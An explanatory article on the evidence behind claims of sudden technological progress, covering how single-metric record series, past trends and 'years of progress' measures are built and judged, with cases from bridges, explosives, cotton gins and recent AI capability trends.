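# Evidence for claims of sudden technological progress: how time series on a single metric are built and judged

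## What a claim of sudden technological progress asserts

To claim sudden technological progress is to say that an invention or discovery put a technology well ahead of its previous course. People have made this claim about the cotton gin, penicillin and nuclear weapons, and now make it about new AI systems. Researchers call such a leap a discontinuity. The George Washington Bridge in New York is one of the clearer examples. Between 1826 and 1929, the record for the longest suspension span rose from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the bridge beat that record by more than 500 metres. Korzekwa (2020) points out in *Description vs simulated prediction* that this gain would have taken more than a century at the old pace.

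Innovation researchers have used the word "discontinuity" for decades. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) reviews some of this work. Anderson and Tushman (1990) distinguished technological discontinuities from the slower improvement that follows once an industry settles on a dominant design. Sood and Tellis (2005) examined 14 technologies and found that performance tended to rise in steps, with little improvement in between, rather than along the single smooth S-curve shown in textbooks.

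AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, took up the subject because it wanted to know whether AI might leap to human-level ability. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by the group, gives reasons to care about such a leap (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across the board). One party might gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, and the change might take the world by surprise. Research priorities would also change, with less need to predict when the present trend reaches human level and more need to find ways to prepare or get some warning.

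People disagreed about how likely such a leap was, and the group thought history might resolve some of this. The result was AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which grew over five years to cover 38 historical trends. Its purpose was to learn how often other technologies had jumped, and in what circumstances. The frequency would give a starting estimate for AI, which researchers could then raise or lower using evidence about AI itself.

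### The 2015 bounty

To find cases, AI Impacts (2015) offered between $50 and $500 for a good example of discontinuous progress. *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) presented the offer as an experiment in research method, open to anyone. An example had to take the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B". Entrants had to send a paragraph describing the example, along with sources to verify it, which the group thought "likely to involve at least one time series of success on a particular metric". As an illustration, the group invented a machine, the "boliolicopter", whose arrival had abruptly raised the top rate of "fermblangling" in sub-freezing weather.

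The joke is useful because it is fairly clear what evidence an entrant would need, even though nobody knows what fermblangling is. The entrant would have to give figures for the fastest fermblangling in the cold at a series of dates before the boliolicopter, and then with it.

AI Impacts paid more for larger jumps, ideally more than 20 times a normal year's progress, and for sharper ones, ideally taking less than a year. It also considered breadth, and was much more interested in rapid adoption of a whole category of software than of one version of one program. Rarity mattered too, because each further example would add less as the collection grew. The group guessed it would pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons, one of only two good examples it had at the time. It closed the offer on 3 November 2016.

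AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions through the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers followed no formal procedure in choosing among them. They favoured trends that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

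The study therefore does not measure how often an ordinary technology jumps. AI Impacts treats the frequency it found as a loose upper bound, but notes that it examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies that seemed a roughly random selection. Between 4 and 12 of them (8 to 24 per cent) had a big discontinuity.

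### Event, metric, trend and departure

The sentence "A caused abrupt progress in metric B" names an event and a metric. The word "abrupt" also implies a past trend and a departure from it.

The event is whatever people credit with the change, and it needs a date. In the AI Impacts collection, the events include a bridge, a missile test, a chemical compound and Columbus's second voyage. It is often easy to show that the event caused the change. When the metric is a record, the new record-holder is itself the event, as the George Washington Bridge was for the longest bridge span in 1931. Causation is harder to show when the metric is less directly tied to the invention. Deaths from syphilis in the United States became much rarer around the time penicillin arrived, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could plausibly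 have been using the drug widely.

A metric is a quantity, together with its unit and the conditions of measurement. Those conditions can determine whether progress counts as sudden. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a message of 98 words in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. Grace estimates that a ship would still have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. So the cable caused abrupt progress in the speed of sending short messages across the Atlantic, but perhaps none for long ones. M'Hamdi and Jeong also ask for the time resolution of the data. This matters because a change that took decades looks instantaneous in figures taken once a century.

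A time series gives the values of one metric at successive dates. Claims about inventions mostly concern the best that anyone had achieved by a certain date, so the series that matters is usually a record series, which keeps a value only if it beats every earlier one. From results of 5, 3, 8, 7 and 9, in that order, the record series keeps 5, 8 and 9. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, define the frontier after n attempts as a running maximum:

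Rₙ = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here xₙ is the result of attempt n, which sets a record if it exceeds Rₙ₋₁. (Where lower is better, as with prices, the maximum becomes a minimum.)

A graph of a record series stays flat until somebody beats the record and then rises at once, so a visible step doesn't prove that anything unusual happened. Yin and Wang examined 6.8 million attempts at some 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and found the same pattern throughout, with long waits followed by short bursts of new records. They count time in attempts, which limits what their results can show about calendar years.

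M'Hamdi and Jeong do measure in years. They used distributors' catalogues to track 29 capabilities of electronic components, and counted any gain of more than about 26 per cent between successive observations as a substantial advance. They found that 77.8 per cent of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. If single-year advances are this common, anyone who calls one abrupt needs something to compare it with.

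A claim of sudden progress compares an event with the past trend, which is the line or curve that a researcher judges to describe progress before the event. AI Impacts normally assumed either linear growth, the same amount every year, or exponential growth, the same percentage every year, and reconsidered the choice as each series went on. It also required at least two earlier data points, because fewer can't establish a trend.

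New kinds of objects raise a similar difficulty. When a factory makes the first scooter of some brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as a separate and probably common phenomenon.

The departure, or discontinuity, is abrupt progress far above what extrapolating the past trend would have predicted. AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at past rates, which is the number of years the past trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the years that actually passed. So if a technology stands still for a century and then makes up all the missed progress at once, AI Impacts records no discontinuity, because the technology has only reached the level the old trend predicted.

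### Moderate, large and robust

A jump worth 10 to 100 years of progress at past rates is a moderate discontinuity, and a jump worth at least 100 years is a large one. These cut-offs are conventions, and AI Impacts had earlier called a 2007 advance in chess programs a discontinuity when it was worth a bit over five years. The later study, with its ten-year threshold, found no discontinuity in chess. Ten years is a very high bar for AI systems, which often have only a few years of measurements. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) called Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of trend, a big jump in the ability to exploit software flaws.

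The size of a discontinuity can mislead when the past trend is unclear. If the data are sparse or noisy, almost any new point will miss the best-guess line, and the miss may look enormous when converted into years of progress. AI Impacts therefore added a grade for clarity, which counts a discontinuity as robust if a researcher judges that it departs clearly from a well-established past trend.

Book production in western Europe shows why this test is needed. The figures come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years and do not follow a tidy curve, so Grace did not find it very surprising for one to be a hundred years ahead of the trend sometimes. The rise after the printing press was about that size and little bigger than others in nearby centuries, so Grace did not grade it as robust. Of the 63 events that produced a discontinuity of any size, only ten produced one that was both large and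 robust. These were Grace's own judgements, and another researcher might classify a case or two differently.

### A jump in level and a change of rate

A discontinuity is a jump in the level of a metric. People who say an invention "changed everything" often mean a lasting change in the rate of progress. Either change can occur without the other.

Suppose the longest flight by any cargo drone has grown by 1 kilometre a year for decades, and then somebody invents a better battery. The battery might add 30 kilometres within a year, after which the record goes back to growing by 1 kilometre a year. Or it might raise the growth rate to 4 kilometres a year from then on. After ten years the record is 39 kilometres higher in the first case and 40 in the second. The 30-kilometre gain is a moderate discontinuity, because it puts the record 29 years ahead of the old trend. The faster growth produces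 no discontinuity, because each year's gain is only three years' more progress than the old trend would have given, but if it continues, the record will soon be far higher than in the first case. The average growth rate over the decade is almost the same in both cases, which is why M'Hamdi and Jeong hold that a long-run growth rate cannot show whether progress came in many small gains or one large one.

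Land speed records come close to a pure change of rate. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the yearly gain went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. The records came so close together, however, that AI Impacts found none of them more than ten years ahead of a single linear trend across the whole series. (Against several shorter trends it found four moderate discontinuities.)

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, had both a jump and a faster pace of progress afterwards. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen put the highest known superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of its past trend, and the pace rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. A new pace doesn't have to last. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was nearly five times as high as any earlier structure on record. It was the first of five record-breaking pyramids, the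 last of which reached 146.5 metres about a century later. Grace notes that nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years after that.

Discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress do seem to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a discontinuity suggests that more fast progress may follow. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and some of the overlap probably comes from the method. AI Impacts generally recognised a new, faster trend only at its third point, so it measured the earliest fast points against the old, slow rate, and they could count as discontinuities for that reason alone.

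Both changes appear together in recent AI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several candidate curves on four metrics. On three of them, the curve that fitted best had a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. On one of the three, an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimates the pace since then at 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. On the fourth metric, from a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line with no jump or change of rate fitted best, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

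## Why a time series on one metric is preferred to other evidence

The size of a discontinuity depends on how much an invention gained and on how fast progress had been before it. A before-and-after comparison gives only the gain, so it can't show whether progress was sudden. Suppose a new pump lifts 900 litres of water a minute and the best pump of four years earlier lifted 500. If the record had been rising by 5 litres a minute each year, the gain equals 80 years of progress, and the new pump came 76 years early. If it had been rising by 100 litres a minute each year, the new pump is exactly on trend.

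Past rates of improvement vary widely between technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives a range of 3.1 to 65 per cent a year for those whose performance researchers had measured over time. A tenfold improvement takes about 75 years at the slowest rate and less than five at the fastest. So a machine ten times better than its predecessor of five years earlier may be far ahead of its technology's past rate or in line with it.

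The earlier figures must also measure the same thing as the later ones. For example, the roof height of a city's tallest building might rise by 2 metres a year until it reaches 300 metres. If the next year's tallest building has a 302-metre roof and a 48-metre mast, and the source for that year measures to the tip of the mast, the series goes from 300 to 350 metres. That looks like 25 years of progress in one year, although roof height stayed on trend. A switch from tip height to roof height could hide a real jump.

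### How much data a series needs

AI Impacts considers a point as a possible discontinuity only if the series has at least two earlier points, the researchers have no strong reason to think that earlier data are missing, and the value at the point is not too ambiguous. A point that fails any of these conditions stays in the series and can still help establish the trend for later points.

Two earlier points are enough to draw a trend line, but they don't show how far progress normally strays from it. The condition about missing data matters most in old series. If no record survives of the best machines from some period, their progress is attributed to the first well-documented machine, and the apparent jump is uninformative. A gap matters less when the known records on either side are close in value, because little progress can have happened between them. AI Impacts therefore put more effort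 into the years just before an apparent jump.

A partial series can sometimes be enough. AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ship, but it had one for the Royal Navy's largest, and it knew that a recent navy ship had been the largest in the world. The world record can never be lower than the navy's, and the two ended level, so the world record can't have risen faster. Even if it had risen as fast as the navy's, the steamship *Great Eastern* would have been far enough ahead to count as a discontinuity, and AI Impacts concluded that it very likely was one.

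### Reputation and lists of inventions

Most inquiries start from an invention's reputation. The cotton gin, for example, is famous for transforming an industry, but its fame doesn't show how quickly ginning had been improving before. Reputation is useful for deciding where to look, but the data may not exist. Of the ninety or so suggestions that AI Impacts collected, about fifty were still unexamined or unfinished at the end of 2019, and it left many out because it had found no relevant data.

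People may also take an invention for a great technical leap because it upended existing companies, as electronic calculators did when they made the skills of firms that built electromechanical ones worthless. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) gives a reason for caution. It followed four industries over 26 years, each of which had met a new technology that made its technical skills obsolete. The established firms as a group tended to decline when anybody could bring the new technology to market with ordinary factories and distributors, but tended to do better when it needed specialised assets that they already owned. How established firms fare therefore depends partly on who controls sales and servicing, which has nothing to do with how far the technology moved ahead of its trend.

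Historians and economists have also compiled lists of major innovations, including a large survey at the University of Sussex. These lists can show whether important inventions cluster in certain periods. But Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, point out that they take a great deal of labour and expert knowledge, and tend to overrate single inventions when much of the progress came through a series of them. Anderson and Tushman's study of cement, glass and minicomputers gives some support to the second point. It found that most of the technical progress took place in "eras of ferment", the periods after a discontinuity when rival designs compete before one becomes standard. A list that names only the first invention therefore credits it with progress that other people made later.

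### Tushman and Anderson's discontinuities

The 1986 study that made "technological discontinuity" a standard term used measurements. In it, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson examined the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries. They defined a discontinuity as an advance so great that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design" could keep older technologies competitive (quoted in Rothaermel and Hill).

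*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* tracked one measure of performance in each of three industries: the daily output of the largest cement kiln, the yearly seat-miles that the most capable airliner could provide, and the processor speed of the fastest minicomputer. It compared each year's best machine with the previous year's and looked for rare, exceptionally large gains. Over a combined 165 years of industry history, it identified eight discontinuities. It classified each by whether it built on the skills of existing firms or made those skills obsolete. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, the airlines had no discontinuities that made existing skills obsolete.

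A separate record for each industry on one metric is much better evidence than a reputation. The definition, though, is about whether old products can compete with new ones. In a field that improves by half every year, a five-year-old machine cannot compete with a new one, even if no invention departed from the trend.

Park and Magee (2016) argue in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that a large gain between two data points is unsurprising in a rapidly improving field, because many intermediate results may be missing. At 65 per cent a year, performance grows about twelvefold in five years. If nobody recorded the machines built in between, the series shows a twelvefold jump that no single inventor made. They conclude that no known result demonstrates a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance, and that researchers should not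 tie changes in price or performance to particular discontinuities.

Measuring a gain in years of progress at past rates partly corrects for gaps in the data. If a metric had been improving by 65 per cent a year, a twelvefold gain over a five-year gap is five years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is zero. The method fails if the field sped up during the gap, because several fast steps then look like one large one. It is also not a statistical test. Singh and colleagues report that long-run performance behaves like a random walk around an exponential curve, meaning that each year's progress varies by chance and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Performance can therefore sometimes move well ahead of its trend and stay there by chance. A statistically reliable jump would have to be larger than this variation is likely to produce.

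AI Impacts published its ten large, robust discontinuities four years after Park and Magee wrote. These cases weaken the objection, especially where the record consists of things people are unlikely to have overlooked, such as bridges. But a researcher judged which ones were robust, and Park and Magee had asked for statistics.

### Patents as a substitute for performance

Park and Magee's own answer is to look for discontinuities in knowledge instead of performance. Each patent cites earlier patents, so a field's patents form a network through which one can trace the descent of ideas. They devised five ways to score a patent's place in this network, and the best of them was:

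Score = C / (1 + B + C) × P

C is the number of main paths (chains of citations through the field's most influential patents) that meet at the patent. B is the number of earlier patents in the field that the patent cites. P, its persistence, measures how much of its knowledge survives in later patents. A patent that cites four others and has a persistence of 0.8 scores 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3 if three main paths meet there, but 0.13 if it lies on only one. A patent therefore scores high if it joined separate lines of work and later inventors kept building on it.

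To test the scores, Park and Magee simulated networks of 600 to 30,000 patents over 30 years and planted a discontinuity in each. The best score ranked the planted patent among the top three with a probability of 96 to 99 per cent. This test favoured the score, because they had designed the planted patent to combine two streams of knowledge and to persist, the two properties that raise a patent's score. A second test, on real patents in magnetic data storage, is better evidence, although it covers only one field. The score gave high ranks to three patents for the giant magnetoresistance sensor, which earlier studies had identified as a breakthrough. Even a perfect score would identify a break in the history of ideas, but would not measure what the invention could do or how early it came.

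The number of patents in a field is no better a measure of performance. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that an exponential curve over time fitted performance well in all 28 technological fields they examined. A power law, in which every doubling of the number of patents brings the same percentage gain in performance, fitted well in fewer than half of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that this work used 73 metrics.

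Citations are more useful for estimating how fast a technology improves. Researchers have good measured series for only about 30 fields, which account for less than 15 per cent of US patents. Long series hardly exist in software and clinical medicine. Singh and colleagues used the measured fields to estimate rates of improvement for the rest. They first sorted about 5 million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 fields. They paired every class in the American patent classification with every class in the international one, and kept the pairs that shared at least 100 patents and more patents than chance would produce.

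They then calculated each patent's centrality, which reflects how often it lies on the citation paths that connect other patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regression on the 30 measured fields gave them a formula for the yearly rate of improvement, K, from a field's average centrality, X:

K = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × e^(σ²/2)

The second factor corrects for working in logarithms. Before that correction, a field with a centrality of 0.5 gets an improvement rate of about 15 per cent a year, and each additional 0.1 of centrality multiplies the rate by about 1.9. The reasoning is that a technology improves faster when it can draw on advances in many others, and that central patents are a sign that it does so.

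The fit is good but far from exact. Earlier work on the same 30 fields found a correlation of 0.8 between the centrality of the patents that each field's patents cite and the logarithm of the field's measured rate, so centrality accounts for a little under two-thirds of the variation between fields. The estimates run from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 per cent, for managing client-server networks. The fastest measured rate was 65 per cent, so the highest estimates are far outside the range of the data used to derive the formula.

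Patenting can also change for reasons unrelated to performance. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) calculates patent-based rates twice, once with applications up to 2005 and once with patents up to 2013, because patenting practice changed in between.

An estimate like this can help assess a claim of sudden progress by giving a rough past rate where nobody has measured one. If a field probably improves by 5 per cent a year, a tenfold gain in two years deserves a closer look. But the formula gives each field a single average rate and does not estimate performance at any date, so it cannot show a jump. It also depends on the 30 measured series for its coefficients.

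### Adoption curves and expert opinion

An adoption curve shows how quickly a new technology spreads, usually as a share of users or sales. Forecasters fit S-shaped curves to such data to predict, for example, when a product will mature and give way to its successor. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes two such curves, the Fisher-Pry and the Gompertz. In the Fisher-Pry curve, the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's grows at a constant percentage rate.

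A curve of this kind looks sudden even when the underlying process is steady. Suppose a new technology starts with 1 per cent of the market, and the ratio of its share to the old technology's doubles every year. Its share will be 7 per cent after three years, 24 after five and 72 after eight. People who first notice it in the fifth year will remember a change that took three years. Adoption can also lag far behind performance. The National Research Council notes that where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, a better product usually can't displace an established one at once unless it is substantially better in several respects, including price and convenience. The adoption share is the right metric for a claim that people took up a technology abruptly, but it is weak evidence that the technology itself improved abruptly.

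Expert opinion can cover almost any question, including those for which no figures survive. But according to the National Research Council, a single expert is especially prone to bias, and a group may follow its most forceful member or settle into groupthink. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force, is meant to prevent this by having experts answer questionnaires anonymously and revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. Some researchers think the method's emphasis on consensus suppresses valuable information.

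Surprise is a poor guide to discontinuity, even when forecasts written before an invention appeared record what experts expected. According to the National Research Council, early forecasts for the personal computer and the mobile phone missed their markets because forecasters did not imagine that falling prices and growing networks of users would combine to make these products so valuable. Prices can fall smoothly and still surprise people when they get low enough for ordinary households to start buying.

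A time series still requires expert judgement, because somebody has to choose the trend and decide whether data are missing. But others can check the points, and anyone who thinks the line is wrong can draw another one and recalculate.

### What one metric leaves out

The best argument against relying on a single metric is that a technology has many properties, and engineers can often improve one by making another worse. The economist Giovanni Dosi described technical progress in 1982 as improvement in "multi-dimensional trade-offs", a phrase that Singh and colleagues quote. A record for speed may come from a machine that is less reliable, costs more and carries less than its rivals. The jump in speed is real, but part of it comes from a trade that engineers could have made earlier. A single metric can also miss progress when an invention improves ten properties modestly and stays close to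 the trend on each of them.

Combining the properties into one score requires deciding how much each should count. Suppose a series of batteries is measured by capacity and lifetime. Both measures rise steadily by 1 point a year, from 100 in 2000 to 110 in 2010 and 120 in 2020. In 2021 a new battery has a capacity of 200 but a lifetime of only 80. The table shows the combined score for three choices of weight.

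| Weight on capacity | Weight on lifetime | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2021 | Years ahead of trend in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 110 | 120 | 200 | 79 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 19 |
| 25% | 75% | 100 | 110 | 120 | 110 | No new record |

The batteries are the same in every row. Depending on the result they wanted, someone could find a discontinuity by giving more weight to capacity or avoid one by giving more weight to lifetime.

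Researchers have developed several ways to make the choice less arbitrary. Joseph Martino, who wrote widely on technology forecasting, proposed treating the state of the art as a trade-off surface, where each point is a combination of properties that engineers could achieve at a given date. They can move along the surface by giving up some of one property for more of another, while real progress pushes the surface outwards. If engineers in 2020 could have built a battery with a capacity of 200 and a lifetime of 80 but chose not to, then the 2021 battery lies on the old surface and represents no progress, even though it sets a record for capacity. Drawing the surface requires several different designs from each date, but historical records often preserve only the most successful one. The researcher must also assume a shape for the surface between the known designs.

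A hedonic index takes its weights from market prices. Economists compare the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each property, then track how the cost of a fixed bundle of properties changes over time. The weights are based on market data, but they reflect the preferences of particular buyers at a particular time. If the new battery attracts customers who care mainly about capacity, the index will show a larger jump with weights estimated from 2021 prices than with weights from 2020 prices.

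Data envelopment analysis, a technique from operations research, compares each product with the best combinations of properties that other products offer, using the weights most favourable to the product being examined. By this standard the 2020 and 2021 batteries are both on the frontier, one for its lifetime and the other for its capacity, and nobody has to decide which property matters more. But a product can reach the frontier by excelling at one thing and being poor at everything else, so a very specialised design may look like a general advance.

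A composite, such as a scale that combines many AI tests, can still serve as the single metric in a time series if the researcher chooses the weights without regard to the suspected jump and uses the same weights at every date. It is simpler to build a separate series for each property that matters, and AI Impacts often collected several related trends for one technology. The choice of metric may matter little for long-run growth, since Singh and colleagues report that different productivity metrics within a field improve at roughly the same rate. But a jump can easily appear in one series and not another, as happened with short and long messages on the transatlantic telegraph, and the claim of sudden progress then holds only for the property that jumped.

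## Choosing what to measure

The Burj Khalifa in Dubai reached its full height of 828 metres in 2009. The previous tallest building was Taipei 101, at 509 metres, and AI Impacts puts the Burj Khalifa about 90 years ahead of the past trend for buildings. Toronto's CN Tower had already reached 553 metres, but it does not count as a building because most of its height is a bare shaft. In the series for all freestanding structures, which includes the CN Tower, the Burj Khalifa was only about 30 years ahead. In the series for all structures, which also includes television masts held up by cables, it produced no discontinuity of ten years or more.

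All three series measure height and differ only in what they include. When two series measure different properties, their results can differ much more.

### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are many people's first example of a technological leap. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found an enormous jump on one metric, energy per unit of mass, but no clear progress on another, cost per unit of energy.

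For energy per unit of mass, AI Impacts used the relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT that would match the explosion from one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder, from about the year 800, has a factor of 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the atomic bomb, had a factor of 1.85 in 1942. Explosives had therefore become 3.7 times as powerful for their weight in 1,142 years, a gain of about 0.11 per cent a year. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. At the old exponential rate, that gain would have taken

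ln(4,500 / 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142] ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000. Its data leave out many explosives made between 800 and 1942, but it checked that none of them beat hexanitrobenzene. The comparison slightly understates the jump, because it counts the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive in a conventional one. Because earlier progress was so slow, the exact number of years means little (a linear trend gives 3.8 million), but AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 when it left out gunpowder. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight.

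The jump has a physical cause. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) compares the energy that different materials store. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical store on her list, holds 142. The weakest nuclear source she lists holds more than 580,000, and nothing lies in between. She adds that a nuclear explosive needs a critical mass to sustain its chain reaction, so nobody could have started with a weak one and improved it gradually.

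The jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons was in power for a given weight. A reader objected, on the basis of total power, that very small nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the power of only 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still some 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Cost is much harder to establish. AI Impacts found few prices for conventional bombs, and the cost of an atomic bomb depends on whether one includes the factories that produced its uranium and plutonium. The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist. The average cost is the cost of the whole programme divided by the number of bombs built so far.

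| Explosive | Basis of the estimate | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 10 cents a pound | $5,600 |
| TNT | 44 cents a pound | $10,400 |
| Early atomic bomb, marginal | $25 million for a bomb of 20,000 tons | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average | $20 billion (2014 dollars) for nine such bombs | $111,000 |
| US weapons planned in 2013 | $60 billion for 3,000 weapons of 50,000 tons | $400 |

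The marginal cost comes from an anecdote. Just before Fat Man's plane took off, Admiral Purnell reportedly asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered "About $25 million". The story was told later, and AI Impacts cites no accounts to support the figure. The average cost is better documented, but it covers only the nine bombs built by the end of Operation Crossroads, a series of nuclear tests in the summer of 1946, and would have fallen with each further bomb.

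The prices of the conventional explosives come from a congressional hearing on a spending bill during the First World War. A speaker said that TNT would cost 44 cents a pound on average and ammonium nitrate 10 to 15.5 cents. AI Impacts used the bottom of that range; using the top would raise its figure for ammonium nitrate from $5,600 to about $8,700. It also treated the prices as 1920 prices, although the bill was from 1918. US consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so treating them as 1918 prices would put TNT at nearly $14,000 a ton, close to the marginal cost of the atomic bomb. The real price of TNT may also have changed in the quarter of a century between the hearing and Nagasaki.

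The largest omission is that the conventional figures cover only the explosive, without the casing, fuse or assembly, while the atomic figures cover a finished weapon. AI Impacts thinks its figures may greatly understate what conventional bombs cost. But even if a finished conventional bomb cost ten times as much as its TNT, the atomic bomb would have been only about six times cheaper at the margin, compared with a gain of more than 2,000 times by weight. AI Impacts had no long series of prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost, and it concluded that nuclear weapons may have brought no progress on this metric. The $400 figure suggests that they became much cheaper later, but it is very rough, and some of the 3,000 weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

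Neither metric includes the cost of delivering the bombs. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that one plane can deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same energy in small bombs takes many planes and crews, which seem to cost far more than the bombs. An American B-29 could carry at most about ten tons, so delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take about 2,000 flights. The cost of delivering explosive energy may therefore have dropped abruptly even if the cost of producing it did not.

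Grace also suggests destruction per dollar, which is closer to what an air force wants but harder to measure. Nuclear weapons would look worse on that metric than on energy per dollar, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. A bomb with a yield of 20,000 tons of TNT flattens only about 740 times the area that a bomb with a one-ton yield does.

### What a metric has to specify

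"Better bombs" turned out to cover at least four metrics, and "better cotton gins" covers more. A gin separates cotton fibres from their seeds. AI Impacts lists eight quantities that a new gin might improve:

- the amount of cotton a gin can clean in a minute in an ideal laboratory test
- the amount that users actually gin in a day
- that daily amount divided by the number of workers
- the same, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers
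- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of injuries to workers
- the number of gins in use
- the value of cotton

A cotton gin that clogs in damp weather might set a laboratory record but do little for users. One that needs three attendants could double a plantation's daily output while reducing output per worker. One that tears the fibres may produce more pounds of cotton but less value. The number of gins depends heavily on the spread of cotton farming, and the value of cotton on demand for cloth, so neither measures the machine alone.

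Even the third item on the list does not specify the variety of cotton, the length of the working day, or whether a person, a horse or a water wheel turns the machine. AI Impacts adds that a full definition would have to cover how the researcher obtains the figure. The amount of cotton users gin per day is different from the amount reported in sources a researcher can find online in a day. The reported amount can jump because a manufacturer published a boastful advertisement.

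AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they come to the purpose of the work. A feature is a good characteristic that falls well short of that purpose, such as the size of a ship or the intensity of a lamp. A performance proxy approximates the purpose, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. A value proxy approximates the all-things-considered worth of the effort, such as the real price of books or the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds per person per day, but AI Impacts tentatively doubts that it was a large jump when measured by cost (*Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*).

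### Metrics based on function

Researchers at MIT have tried to choose metrics by a general rule instead of case by case. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, start from what a technology does. They classify technologies by an operation (such as storing, transporting or transforming) and by what it acts on, which can be matter, energy or information. A battery stores energy, a power line transports it and an engine transforms it. The metric then usually takes the form

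performance = useful output / limited input

The metrics for energy storage are watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. For engines and motors, the metrics are watts per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. For power lines, the metric is watts multiplied by kilometres, both as a total and per dollar of construction cost.

A metric that divides an output by an input can track a technology across different designs. Lead-acid, nickel-cadmium and lithium batteries can all be measured in watt-hours per kilogram, so a new type enters the same series as the old ones. Dividing by an input also removes gains that come only from building something bigger, because a battery twice the size stores twice the energy but no more per kilogram.

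The choice of input still matters. From about 1980, lithium batteries surpassed lead-acid ones in energy stored by weight and by volume, but no other battery had overtaken lead-acid in energy stored per dollar by 2005, when the data end. For power lines, the total grew by 13.2 per cent a year from 1889 to 2005, doubling about every six years. Per dollar it grew by only 4.3 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 years, because higher voltages and longer distances also made the lines more expensive. Koh and Magee warn that their construction costs are unreliable, but they think the slower growth is real. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that data from the 28 fields Magee and colleagues later examined gave similar yearly rates whether researchers divided by cost or by another constraint, such as volume.

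Koh and Magee found steady exponential progress on nearly all their metrics and no clear discontinuities, even where one technology displaced another. Gaps in their data weaken this as evidence that progress on sensible metrics is smooth. They left out nuclear fission and fusion, as well as explosives, the latter partly because it is hard to get useful work from them. Their energy data therefore exclude the best-known jump. They also had very little data on the years when electricity replaced belts, shafts and ropes for transporting power. By 1890 electrical transmission was perhaps a hundred times as capable as mechanical transmission, and Koh and Magee allow that its introduction may have been a modest discontinuity.

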